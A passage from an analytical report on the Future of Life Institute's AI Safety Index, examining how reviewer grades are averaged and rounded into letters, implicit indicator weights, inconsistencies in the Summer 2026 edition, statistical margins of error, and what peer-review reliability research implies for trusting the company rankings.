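The survey is the companies' main chance to add to the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also includes their replies to some allegations, such as Alibaba's statement that US claims about its military ties are "completely false". But FLI describes no stage at which companies check their draft entries for mistakes. OpenAI does let its own outside testers confirm the accuracy of any summary of their findings that it plans to publish, according to its entry in the sheets.

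Such a check might have caught a puzzling entry under Alibaba Cloud. The Current Harms sheet lists survey answers about the company's emergency planning, including a 24-hour duty roster and the ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, but Alibaba Cloud did not answer the survey. The answers may belong to Z.ai, which did answer it and which FLI praises elsewhere for its "incident-response infrastructure". If so, reviewers may have given Alibaba Cloud credit for Z.ai's work, and the two companies are almost tied overall.

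Companies could also contest the definitions. A developer that releases its models openly, such as Mistral, could argue that the fine-tuning indicator penalises open release, because FLI treats it as a risk and notes that Mistral's models have no safeguards against tampering. The privacy indicator favours open release, since customers can run a downloaded model without sending their data to anyone. FLI lets each reviewer decide which indicator matters more.

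## How do separate reviewers' grades become one letter?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) averages its reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores and converts the result back into a letter. Some of the choices in this calculation have a large effect on the published grades. For example, Anthropic would have received a B- instead of a C+ in Summer 2026 if FLI had rounded scores to the nearest letter.

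### The calculation

FLI assigns domains to reviewers by expertise, so not every reviewer grades every domain. Reviewers give every company a letter grade in each of their assigned domains, weighing the indicators within a domain as they see fit.

FLI then replaces the letters with their values on the GPA scale. If n reviewers grade a company in a domain, and their letters are worth g₁, g₂ and so on up to gₙ, the formulas are:

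Domain score: D = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) ÷ n

Overall score: S = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + D₅ + D₆) ÷ 6

The Future of Life Institute described the second step most clearly in Summer 2025, when it called the overall grade the "unweighted average across all six domains".

Here is an invented company with three reviewers, two of whom each skip one domain:

| Domain | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Domain score | Domain letter |
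|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | B (3.0) | C+ (2.3) | C (2.0) | 2.43 | C+ |
| Current Harms | C (2.0) | C- (1.7) | – | 1.85 | C- |
| Safety Frameworks | B- (2.7) | C (2.0) | D+ (1.3) | 2.00 | C |
| Existential Safety | – | D (1.0) | F (0) | 0.50 | F |
| Governance and Accountability | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) | D (1.0) | 1.87 | C- |
| Information Sharing | B (3.0) | B- (2.7) | B- (2.7) | 2.80 | B- |

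The six domain scores add up to 11.45, so the overall score, their average, is 1.91. That earns a C-, even though 1.91 is closer to a C (2.0) than to a C- (1.7).

FLI averages grades within each domain first, so a reviewer has more influence in a domain that fewer people grade. In the example, each of the two Existential Safety grades makes up a twelfth of the overall score, while each of the three Risk Assessment grades makes up an eighteenth. FLI hasn't said how many people graded each domain in 2026. In the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), at least four reviewers graded every domain, and FLI picked separate subsets of the panel for Existential Safety and Current Harms. One domain may therefore have lower grades than another partly because stricter people graded it.

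The 2024 report can also be used to check the formulas, because it includes a number beside every domain letter. Averaging those numbers gives exactly the published overall score for four of the six companies. The averages for the other two, Zhipu AI and Meta, are off by less than 0.02, which doesn't change their letters.

FLI made one adjustment of its own that year and planned another. It deducted one grade step in the domain then called Transparency and Communication from companies that did not engage with its survey, and advised reviewers not to factor participation into their own grades. Since then, answering the survey has been an ordinary indicator, which reviewers can weigh heavily or ignore.

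The other adjustment was a bonus of a third of a point for the two smaller companies, xAI and Zhipu AI. The Future of Life Institute described the bonus in its instructions to reviewers, then dropped it for simplicity and reported that dropping it had not changed the ranking. That appears to be wrong, because the bonus would have lifted Zhipu AI from 1.11 to about 1.44, ahead of OpenAI on 1.32.

### The cut-off for each letter

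FLI does not explain how it turns a score back into a letter, but its published grades make it fairly clear that it rounds down to the nearest letter value. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, is 0.04 short of a B- (2.7), so it becomes a C+ (2.3).

This rule is an inference, but the evidence is strong. FLI's scorecards for the four editions give 30 overall scores with their letters, and the 2024 report adds 36 domain scores with theirs. All 66 pairs fit the rule, whereas rounding to the nearest letter would give a different result in 30 of them. FLI also calls the GPA values "grade boundaries", which suggests it treats them as minimums.

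The choice between rounding down and rounding to the nearest letter matters a good deal. In Summer 2026 it would have changed six of the nine overall grades:

| Company | Score | Published letter | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
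| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

One of the Future of Life Institute's key findings from these grades is that inadequate safety is a global problem, because one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed. The finding may be true, but under a different rounding rule only Mistral would fail, and the grades would no longer provide this evidence for it.

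Both rules are defensible. A candidate who scores 49.6 on an exam with a pass mark of 50 normally fails, and it is similarly reasonable to require a 2.7 for a B-. But rounding down means that the published letter is usually a little lower than the panel's average. Suppose six reviewers give a company a B- in a domain and the seventh gives it a C+. The average is 2.64, so the published grade is a C+, which only one of them gave.

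Rounding also hides differences within domains, because the Summer 2026 scorecard gives only letters for them. Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud by 0.01, even though the two have the same letter in five domains and Z.ai has the lower one in the sixth, Governance and Accountability (an F against a D-). This is possible because FLI averages the unrounded domain scores, and Z.ai must have scored higher in at least one of the five domains where the letters match.

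For the same reason, readers can't reconstruct a company's overall score from its letters. For all nine companies, the average of the six published letters' values is 0.06 to 0.31 below the official score, as expected if FLI also rounds domain scores down. FLI seems to use the hidden decimals when it describes the results, since it reports that OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a C+.

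### Inconsistencies in the Summer 2026 report

The Summer 2026 report contains several contradictions, including one about OpenAI's overall grade. In the text of the results section, the Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI a C+ for its score of 2.28. OpenAI has a C in the scorecard, which appears twice in the report, and in the online version, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The C is almost certainly the intended grade, because 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so the letter in the text may be left over from an older draft.

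The second contradiction concerns Existential Safety. The Future of Life Institute writes that "No company exceeds C-" in this domain, and repeats the sentence on its website, but the highest grade in the scorecard is a D+, one step lower. The sentence is true, but it would be a strange way to describe a domain in which no company got a C-. It is unclear whether the panel's average changed late in the process or someone made a mistake.

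FLI also describes the scale in two ways. The PDF report includes plus and minus grades, from 4.3 for an A+ downwards. The website gives values only for whole letters, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, although the scorecard directly above them uses pluses and minuses. The previous edition had the same mismatch between its two-page summary, FLI's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which gave the full scale, and its web page, which gave the short one. The full scale must be the one FLI uses, since a C+ would otherwise have no value.

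FLI also makes smaller mistakes. It refers to "eight companies" and then names nine. Its overview of the indicators describes Governance and Accountability as a measure of how openly companies share information, which sounds like a description of Information Sharing.

None of this shows that FLI calculated a score incorrectly. But the individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation and have to trust FLI's own checking. These errors are a reason to trust it a little less.

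### What the numbers assume

Averaging grades on the GPA scale, where each step between letters is worth 1.0, assumes that every step represents the same amount of improvement. An A and a C average to a B only if going from C to B is as large an improvement as going from B to A. FLI's descriptions of the grades give little reason to think so. On the 2024 scale for Risk Assessment, a company got an F if it had not seriously engaged in risk assessment and a D if its assessments were insufficient to gauge the risk. A B meant very rigorous assessments in every area, and an A required a detailed understanding of all risks, including their likelihoods. Moving from F to D might take a few months of work, but probably no one yet knows how to move from B to A.

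The values assigned to the letters hardly affect the order of the four leading companies. In Summer 2026, Anthropic's letter was at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's was at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's was at least as high as Meta's. Almost any set of values that makes a better letter worth more would therefore keep these four in the same order. The order of the other five is less secure. For example, xAI beats DeepSeek in three domains but does worse in Current Harms, so their order depends partly on what each letter is worth.

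The scale is especially coarse at the bottom. Most neighbouring letters are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, but a D- is worth 0.7 and an F is worth 0, so choosing between these two grades changes a reviewer's score about twice as much as any other single step. FLI's cut-off rule also turns every average below 0.7 into an F. If three reviewers give a company a D- and a fourth gives it an F, the average is 0.53 and the company gets an F.

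Something similar happened in 2024. Zhipu AI, xAI and Meta had not published safety frameworks, and each scored 0.35 in that domain. On the Future of Life Institute's scale, a panel of seven or fewer can average 0.35 only if half the reviewers give an F and the other half a D-. The institute published an F for all three companies.

In Summer 2026, 18 of the 54 domain grades were Fs, and some of these also included better marks from individual reviewers. Mistral received five Fs and a D-. If every reviewer had given it an F in those five domains, its overall score would have been at most 0.17, because a D- average is always below 1.0. Its actual score was 0.33, so at least one reviewer must have given it a better grade in a domain where the published letter is an F.

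FLI could reduce the influence of a single harsh or generous reviewer by using the median, which is the middle grade when the grades are put in order. Suppose five reviewers give a company B, B, B-, C+ and F. The mean is 2.20, which is a C, while the median is a B-. With an odd number of reviewers, the median is always a grade that one of them gave, so it doesn't depend on the numbers assigned to the letters.

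The median can be unstable when a panel splits into two camps. If four of seven reviewers give an F and three give a B, the median is an F, but if one of the four switches sides, it jumps to a B. The mean would only move from 1.29 to 1.71. A reviewer who correctly spotted a serious problem that the others missed would also have little effect on the median.

Taking the median of the six domain grades would be worse than taking the mean. Anthropic's median domain grade is a B-, and it would stay a B- even if its Existential Safety grade fell to an F. A safety rating should reflect a company's worst area. The mean does, although good grades elsewhere can still make up for a bad one.

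### How much each indicator counts

Because the six domains count equally but contain different numbers of indicators, each indicator has an implicit weight. If a reviewer weighs all the indicators in a domain equally, each one accounts for the following share of the overall score:

| Domain | Indicators | Share per indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 1/24 (4.2%) |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 1/24 (4.2%) |
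| Governance and Accountability | 4 | 1/24 (4.2%) |
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 1/36 (2.8%) |
| Current Harms | 9 | 1/54 (1.9%) |
| Information Sharing | 10 | 1/60 (1.7%) |

Each indicator in the first three domains counts two and a half times as much as one in Information Sharing. The twelve indicators in those three domains make up half of the overall score, and the remaining 25 make up the other half.

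Some of the resulting weights are hard to defend as a ranking of what matters. Three of the four indicators in Governance and Accountability are about whistleblowing, and together they account for 12.5% of the overall score. The four sets of safety benchmarks account for 7.4%, and testing for dangerous capabilities, probably the most important thing a company does before it releases a model, accounts for 2.8%. FLI may not have intended these weights, since they follow from how it happened to divide up the subject.

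The shares can also change when FLI reorganises the index. In Summer 2025, lobbying on safety regulation was one of five indicators in Governance and Accountability, which made it worth 1/30 of the total. By Winter 2025, FLI had renamed it policy engagement and moved it to Information Sharing, where it was one of ten indicators. This halved its implicit weight, although FLI didn't say that lobbying had become less important.

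Weighting all 37 indicators equally would be just as arbitrary but would produce different grades. Each domain would then count in proportion to its number of indicators, so Information Sharing would make up 27% of the overall score and Existential Safety 11%. Among the leaders, Anthropic would score between 2.74 and 2.86 (B-) and OpenAI between 2.30 and 2.43 (C+), based on a rough calculation from the published letters and overall scores. Both companies do well in Information Sharing and badly in Existential Safety.

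### Letting reviewers choose the weights

In practice, reviewers don't have to weigh indicators equally, and there is a good case for this freedom because some indicators matter more than others. The Information Sharing domain includes five voluntary commitments, such as submitting a report to the G7, alongside a company's record of reporting serious incidents to governments. With equal weights, a company could get half the credit in the domain by signing commitments and submitting forms. Reviewers can instead treat these as minor and focus on incident reporting.

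Experts can also respond to facts that a fixed formula would handle badly. Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but reviewers lowered its grade because the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what people can say about their employer. That seems right, because a good policy does little if employees have seen people punished for speaking up. Under fixed weights, Meta would still have received credit for the policy. Companies could also use fixed weights to work out exactly which improvements would raise their grades with the least effort, and some would make those first.

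But nobody can then tell why two reviewers disagree. Here are three imaginary reviewers grading a company's governance. Real reviewers probably form an overall impression instead of calculating a grade, but the problem is the same.

| Indicator | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company structure | A, weight 25% | A, weight 70% | C, weight 25% |
| Openness of whistleblowing policy | D, weight 25% | D, weight 10% | B, weight 25% |
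| Quality of whistleblowing policy | D, weight 25% | D, weight 10% | D, weight 25% |
| Whistleblowing track record | C, weight 25% | C, weight 10% | C, weight 25% |
| Weighted average | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Domain grade | C | B | C |

Reviewers 1 and 2 agree about every fact, but their grades are a full letter apart because Reviewer 2 cares mostly about company structure. Reviewers 1 and 3 disagree about two of the four indicators and still give the same grade. Someone who saw only the domain grades would wrongly conclude that Reviewers 1 and 3 agreed and that Reviewer 2 had read the evidence differently.

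Disagreements about facts and disagreements about priorities call for different responses. If reviewers disagree about whether a whistleblowing policy protects contractors, someone can check the policy. If they disagree about whether whistleblowing matters more than company structure, more evidence may not help, and the average is a compromise between their priorities. Reviewers' written comments can sometimes show which kind of disagreement it is, but comments are optional, and FLI publishes only selected quotations without names.

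A reviewer can also use this discretion to weight indicators differently for different companies. The clearest case is military work, which reviewers weighed explicitly only for Anthropic, perhaps because the evidence about Anthropic was more serious. But if an indicator lowers one company's grade and plays no part in another's, the two grades don't measure quite the same thing.

A third possible source of disagreement is that reviewers may be working from different evidence. In 2024, the Future of Life Institute reasonably told them they could use any additional information or expert insight they had.

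More detailed grades would show these differences. FLI's reviewers give a safety framework one overall letter, whereas *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, a proposal published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides the assessment into seven criteria and 21 indicators. Graders give each criterion its own letter from A to F, so two people who disagree can at least see which criterion they disagree about.

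Using the same approach across the whole index would be a lot of work for volunteer reviewers. A reviewer who covers every domain currently assigns 54 grades, six for each of the nine companies. Grading each indicator separately would take 333 grades.

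## How much do expert reviewers agree, and how precise is their average?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives no statistic on agreement between reviewers in the methodology of its Summer 2026 report. Readers have to judge the grades' reliability from the mathematics of averaging and from research into similar panels. These suggest that the panel can separate the leading companies from the weakest, but that most of the gaps between neighbouring companies are too small to trust.

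### Measuring agreement

Suppose four invented reviewers grade five invented companies in one domain, using only whole letters:

| Company | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Reviewer 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | A (4) | B (3) | B (3) | C (2) | 3.0 |
| Company 2 | A (4) | C (2) | B (3) | D (1) | 2.5 |
| Company 3 | B (3) | C (2) | C (2) | D (1) | 2.0 |
| Company 4 | C (2) | C (2) | D (1) | D (1) | 1.5 |
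| Company 5 | C (2) | D (1) | D (1) | F (0) | 1.0 |
| Reviewer's average | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The simplest measure is exact agreement, which is how often two reviewers give a company the same grade. Four reviewers form six pairs, so there are 30 comparisons across the five companies. The grades match in only five of those comparisons, or 17%.

Exact agreement understates how much the reviewers agree, because it counts a B against a C as just as bad as an A against an F. It also doesn't reflect that no two reviewers in the table put a pair of companies in opposite orders. They mostly differ in severity, with Reviewer 1 a full grade above the panel's average and Reviewer 4 a full grade below it.

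Some matches also happen by chance, especially when most grades are Fs. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 if reviewers match no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always match. Kappa has several versions, and the choice between them can determine whether agreement looks strong or weak. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of a German journal, argues that peer review looks more reliable under an alternative to the usual kappa.

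The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits letter grades better, because it takes account of how far apart the grades are. It is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the companies, and it normally runs from 0 to 1. To calculate it, one splits the variation into three variances:

- Vc is the variance between companies that the reviewers see in common.
- Vr is the variance between reviewers in severity.
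- Ve is everything else, mainly one reviewer's particular opinion of one company.

The ICC for a single reviewer then comes in two versions:

Agreement on grades: ICC = Vc ÷ (Vc + Vr + Ve)

Agreement on relative position: ICC = Vc ÷ (Vc + Ve)

The second version leaves out Vr because a reviewer who is equally strict with everyone doesn't change how the companies compare.

To estimate the variances from the table, let n be the number of companies (5) and k the number of reviewers (4). The calculation starts with three intermediate figures:

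- Mc = k × (sum of the squared differences between each company's average and the overall average) ÷ (n − 1) = 4 × 2.5 ÷ 4 = 2.5
- Mr = n × (the same sum for the reviewers' averages) ÷ (k − 1) = 5 × 2 ÷ 3 = 3.33
- Me = (sum of the squared leftovers) ÷ ((n − 1) × (k − 1)) = 2 ÷ 12 = 0.17

A leftover is the part of a grade that the two averages don't predict. For example, Company 2 averages 2.5 and Reviewer 1's average is 1.0 higher than the panel's, so the predicted grade is 3.5. The actual grade is 4, so the leftover is 0.5.

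The variances are Ve = Me = 0.17, Vc = (Mc − Me) ÷ k = 0.58, and Vr = (Mr − Me) ÷ n = 0.63. A single reviewer therefore has an ICC of 0.42 for grades and 0.78 for relative position.

The Spearman-Brown formula converts the reliability of one reviewer into the reliability of a panel's average:

Rₖ = k × R₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

Here R₁ is the ICC for one reviewer, k is the number of reviewers, and Rₖ is the ICC for their average. For the invented panel, the results are:

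| | One reviewer | Average of four |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on grades | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Agreement on relative position | 0.78 | 0.93 |

An average can therefore be fairly reliable even when a single reviewer is not, because individual errors partly cancel out. Errors cancel out this way only if reviewers make them independently.

### A margin of error for FLI's scores

Without the individual grades, any margin of error has to be based on assumptions, and the estimate here uses two. The first is that the grades for one company in one domain have a standard deviation of 0.8 grade points, close to the 0.9 in the invented table. For a company that averages a C+, about two-thirds of the grades would then fall roughly between a C- and a B. The second is that four reviewers grade each domain, the minimum in 2024.

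The standard error measures how much a score would typically move if FLI had picked a different panel of the same kind. For a domain score, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of reviewers:

0.8 ÷ √4 = 0.4

The standard error of the overall score depends on whether the errors in the six domains are related. If ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two domains, then:

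Standard error of the overall score = 0.4 × √((1 + 5ρ) ÷ 6)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard error is 0.16. If the same reviewers are strict in every domain, ρ is 1 and the standard error stays at 0.4, because averaging over domains removes none of the error. ρ is probably somewhere in between, since a reviewer who is strict about risk assessment is likely to be strict about safety frameworks too, but FLI doesn't assign every reviewer to every domain. With ρ at 0.5, the standard error would be 0.31.

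A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score covers about 95% of the results that different panels would give. For Anthropic's score of 2.66, that range would be 2.34 to 2.98 (C+ to B-) in the best case and 1.88 to 3.44 (C- to B+) in the worst. A different panel could easily have given Anthropic another letter grade, even with the same evidence.

These figures depend on the assumptions. If all seven reviewers graded every domain, the standard error of the overall score would be between 0.12 and 0.30. The standard error is probably smaller for the weakest companies, because reviewers can't give a grade below an F. If two reviewers give an F and two give a D-, the standard deviation of their grades is only about 0.4, half the assumed value.

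The calculation also treats the reviewers as a random sample from a larger pool of suitable experts, although FLI chose them deliberately. It covers only the uncertainty from the choice of reviewers, so any mistakes in the grading sheets would add further error.

### Which ranks are secure?

A reviewer's overall strictness affects companies' ranks less than their letter grades, because each reviewer grades all nine companies in a domain. A strict reviewer lowers every company's score by about the same amount, so the gaps between companies barely change. Reviewers can distort those gaps only by being unusually harsh or generous towards a particular company.

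If, to be cautious, we attribute the whole assumed standard deviation of 0.8 to reviewers' opinions of particular companies and none of it to their general severity, the standard error of a gap between two companies is √2 times that of a single score. It is 0.23 if a reviewer's opinion of a company varies independently from domain to domain, and 0.57 if a reviewer who overrates a company does so in every domain. To be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, a gap would have to be at least 0.45 in the first case and 1.1 in the second.

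| Neighbours in the Summer 2026 ranking | Gap | At least 0.45? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 0.38 | No |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 0.27 | No |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | 0.69 | Yes |
| Meta and Z.ai | 0.44 | Just short |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | 0.01 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud and xAI | 0.22 | No |
| xAI and DeepSeek | 0.18 | No |
| DeepSeek and Mistral | 0.14 | No |

Only one of the eight gaps passes the easier test, and none passes the harder one. Comparisons between companies further apart are much more reliable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each lead all of the bottom five by more than 1.1, so their lead holds even in the worst case. Meta probably belongs between the two groups, but this is less certain.

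Anthropic's first place is likely but not certain. Its lead over OpenAI falls short of 0.45, but the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic led in five of the six domains. If each domain were a coin toss between two equally good companies, Anthropic would win at least five about 11% of the time. This result is suggestive, but it isn't separate evidence because it comes from the same grades as the overall scores.

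If the standard deviation for the bottom five were only 0.4, the gap required for a clear difference would halve to about 0.23. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would then be clearly ahead of DeepSeek and Mistral, but no company in the group would be clearly ahead of the one ranked just below it.

### What peer review shows

Scientific peer review is a well-studied case of experts grading complicated documents, and the reviewers agree only weakly. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of a single reviewer was 0.34, or 0.23 under a model that gives more weight to large studies. The average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.17.

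The lower figure may be more accurate. Studies that covered more manuscripts tended to find less agreement, which suggests that small studies mainly got published when they found high agreement. Reviewers in the natural sciences didn't agree noticeably more than those in the social sciences, so a more technical subject doesn't seem to increase agreement much.

Research on grant applications is even less encouraging. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

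*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a presentation to the NIH by Carnes and Pier (2017), reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08 for individual reviewers. On this measure of agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance and 0.8 or more counts as reliable. After the panels discussed the applications, members of the same panel agreed more closely (alpha rose to 0.67), but different panels agreed no better than chance (alpha was -0.05).

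*Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that researchers found individual reviewers were consistent with themselves but had no common way of turning a number of weaknesses into a score, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. FLI's reviewers could have the same problem if they agree about a company's failings but not about whether they deserve a C or a D.

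In a larger study, *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) used data from 412 scientists who reviewed 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. They estimated that the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of only 0.2, and that it takes 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same answer.

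Reviewers agreed most about the applicant's quality. Forscher and colleagues suggest this may be because reviewers could count past grants and publications, which produces agreement whether or not it identifies good science. FLI's reviewers could similarly agree by counting a company's published policies.

### Giving the same papers to two panels

The most direct way to test a panel is to have a second panel do the same work. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, have done this twice. In 2014, two separate committees reviewed the same 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on 43 of them (26%), and that each accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted.

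*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of them, whereas they would have disagreed on 35.1% if they had decided at random. Again, a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Accept-or-reject decisions exaggerate small differences near the cut-off, just as letter grades do. The committees' average scores are more informative, and the correlation between them directly estimates a panel's reliability. This correlation was 0.55 in 2014, and in 2021 it was 0.58 for the initial scores and 0.59 for the final ones. With about three reviewers per paper, this implies a reliability of around 0.3 for a single reviewer, in line with the journal studies.

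Cortes and Lawrence also divided the variance in scores into the three parts defined above: 1.28 came from the paper's quality, 0.24 from the reviewer's severity, and 1.27 from the reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. This model is probably too optimistic about agreement, since it implies a correlation of about 0.75 between averages of three reviewers, well above the 0.55 they observed. But Forscher and colleagues likewise found that severity explained much less than the leftover variation. If FLI's panel is similar, most of its disagreement can change companies' ranks.

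Reviewers also seem to agree more about weak work than about strong work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the best. Two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, and if each had accepted only the papers it picked out for special attention, it would have rejected 89% of the other's choices. This pattern is partly because two reviewers who each reject most applications will often reject the same ones by chance. Still, FLI's reviewers probably find it easier to agree that Mistral deserves an F than on how far Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI.

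*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) found smaller differences between reviewers. It covered 24,897 applications for EU research funding, each scored by three people. The three scores for an application typically differed from their average by 5.4 points out of 100, which would be about 0.23 on FLI's scale from 0 to 4.3. If FLI's reviewers were this close, the margins of error above would be far too wide. But 5.4 points is a small deviation only if the applications' scores differ from one another by much more.

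It is also hard to predict which reviewers will disagree. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, among other factors, had mostly small effects on disagreement. This suggests that FLI couldn't greatly improve agreement just by choosing more experienced reviewers.

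The table below gives these results for one reviewer and for four so that readers can compare them. The four-reviewer figures come from the Spearman-Brown formula, as do the one-reviewer figures except those for the journal studies.

| Source | Reliability of one reviewer | Average of four |
|---|---|---|
| Journal papers (Bornmann and colleagues) | 0.23–0.34 | 0.54–0.67 |
| NIH proposals (Forscher and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.25 |
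| NeurIPS papers (Cortes and Lawrence; Beygelzimer and colleagues) | about 0.3 | about 0.6 |

### Do AI safety experts agree with one another?

AI safety is a small field, and its experts may agree with each other more than scientists in general do. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what the leading AI developers should do to manage risk. The 51 who answered rated 50 practices from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

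Respondents were close to a consensus, with 85.2% supporting each practice on average and 4.6% opposing it. Testing for dangerous capabilities and third-party audits of models, both of which FLI's reviewers look for, each had about 98% support. Only 16.2% opposed the most disputed practice, a rule against deploying models much more capable than any existing one.

Company staff agreed with the list more than academics did. On a scale from -2 to 2, average agreement was 1.54 among the 25 company staff and 1.16 among the 13 academics. Both groups were small.

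This shows that experts share many standards, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would give a company the same grade. Schuett and colleagues suspect that agreement was high partly because they described the practices in abstract terms. They also acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew, and that their sample leaned strongly towards people with a record in this field.

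Grading requires more specific judgments. In its Summer 2026 report, FLI lists Anthropic's commitment to third-party audits as progress, while the reviewers note in their comments on risk assessment that the company has "no independent audit". Both can be true, since a company can commit to audits before having one, but people who support audits could reasonably disagree about how much credit the commitment deserves.

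The survey's respondents also didn't rank the practices by importance, so two people who supported all 50 could still weight them very differently. Respondents were more divided on open release than on most practices, with 13.7% opposing a rule against releasing unsafe models openly. That minority is small, but its objection concerns the same issue as Mistral's complaint about FLI's method.

### How well do these comparisons fit FLI?

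FLI's reviewers probably agree more than peer reviewers do, partly because they all receive the same grading sheets. Some split decisions at NeurIPS arose because one committee noticed a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other missed. This should happen less often when everyone starts from the same facts.

Each reviewer grades every company in a domain, which also helps. Bornmann and colleagues describe a trial of a similar arrangement for grant applications, in which a few expert "readers" each assessed all the proposals in their subfield. With an average of 4.3 readers per proposal, the reliability of their ratings of the researchers was 0.88. That implies about 0.63 for one reader, roughly twice the usual figure for journals. But the readers were also more expert than ordinary reviewers, so the arrangement may not explain all of the difference.

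The companies' practices also vary widely, and scores are more reliable when the things being graded differ more. The nine overall scores in Summer 2026 have a variance of 0.72. With a standard error of 0.16, error would account for only 0.03 of that variance, and reliability would be about 0.96. Even with a standard error of 0.4, reliability would be about 0.8.

Among the top three companies, the variance is only 0.11. Reliability would fall to about 0.75 with the smaller standard error, and with the larger one, error could account for all the differences between the three. The NIH experiment by Pier and colleagues was more like this comparison of top companies, because it included only high-quality applications. Its results are therefore too pessimistic for FLI's ranking as a whole, but they are good reason for caution about the order of the top three.

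On the other hand, FLI's broad domains and free weighting probably reduce agreement. Peer reviewers have a similar problem when they judge a proposal's "significance", which can mean many things. Forscher and colleagues estimated that a reliability of even 0.5 on that criterion would require 17 to 21 reviewers.

In the published comments on Risk Assessment, two reviewers singled out OpenAI for covering the widest range of risks, while another praised Anthropic's tests for autonomous research and for scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developers didn't intend). All three may have read the evidence the same way and differed only over whether breadth matters more than depth. This kind of disagreement probably affects the leading companies most, because companies that publish little give reviewers less to weigh.

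## What do the scorecards disclose about disagreement?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) discloses very little about how far its reviewers disagree. It names the panel, publishes the evidence and quotes some comments, but since Summer 2025 it has said that individual grades are confidential. None of its four scorecards includes a range, a standard deviation or any other measure of spread.

The Future of Life Institute disclosed less about its grading in Summer 2026 than in the previous edition. In Winter 2025, it required at least three reviewers for each domain and published every domain score to two decimal places. For Summer 2026, it gives no minimum number of reviewers, doesn't say who graded what, and publishes domain results only as letter grades.

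### What the Winter 2025 decimals reveal

The two-decimal scores often show how many people graded a domain. Letter grades have values with one decimal place, such as 2.3 or 2.7, so an average of five of them is always a multiple of 0.02. All eight companies' scores for Governance and Accountability in Winter 2025 are multiples of 0.02 (for example, Anthropic had 2.82 and OpenAI 2.54). This would be unlikely with most other panel sizes, so five people probably graded that domain.

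The same reasoning gives these estimates for three of the six domains:

| Domain, Winter 2025 | Likely number of graders (out of 8) |
|---|---|
| Current Harms | 3 |
| Governance and Accountability | 5 |
| Existential Safety | 6 |

Six is the only number of reviewers that fits all the Existential Safety scores. For Current Harms, six or seven reviewers are possible but much less likely than three. These estimates assume that everyone who graded a domain graded every company in it, which may not always be true. In Information Sharing, seven of the scores fit five reviewers, but Meta's 0.85 doesn't, perhaps because one reviewer skipped Meta.

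If only three people graded Current Harms, each determined a third of a company's grade in that domain. The margins of error in the previous section are based on four graders per domain, so they may be too narrow for this one. Readers can't repeat the exercise for Summer 2026, because it doesn't work with letter grades.

### What an average hides

Suppose three reviewers all give a company a C, while another company gets an A, a C and an F. Both average 2.0, and FLI would publish a C for both.

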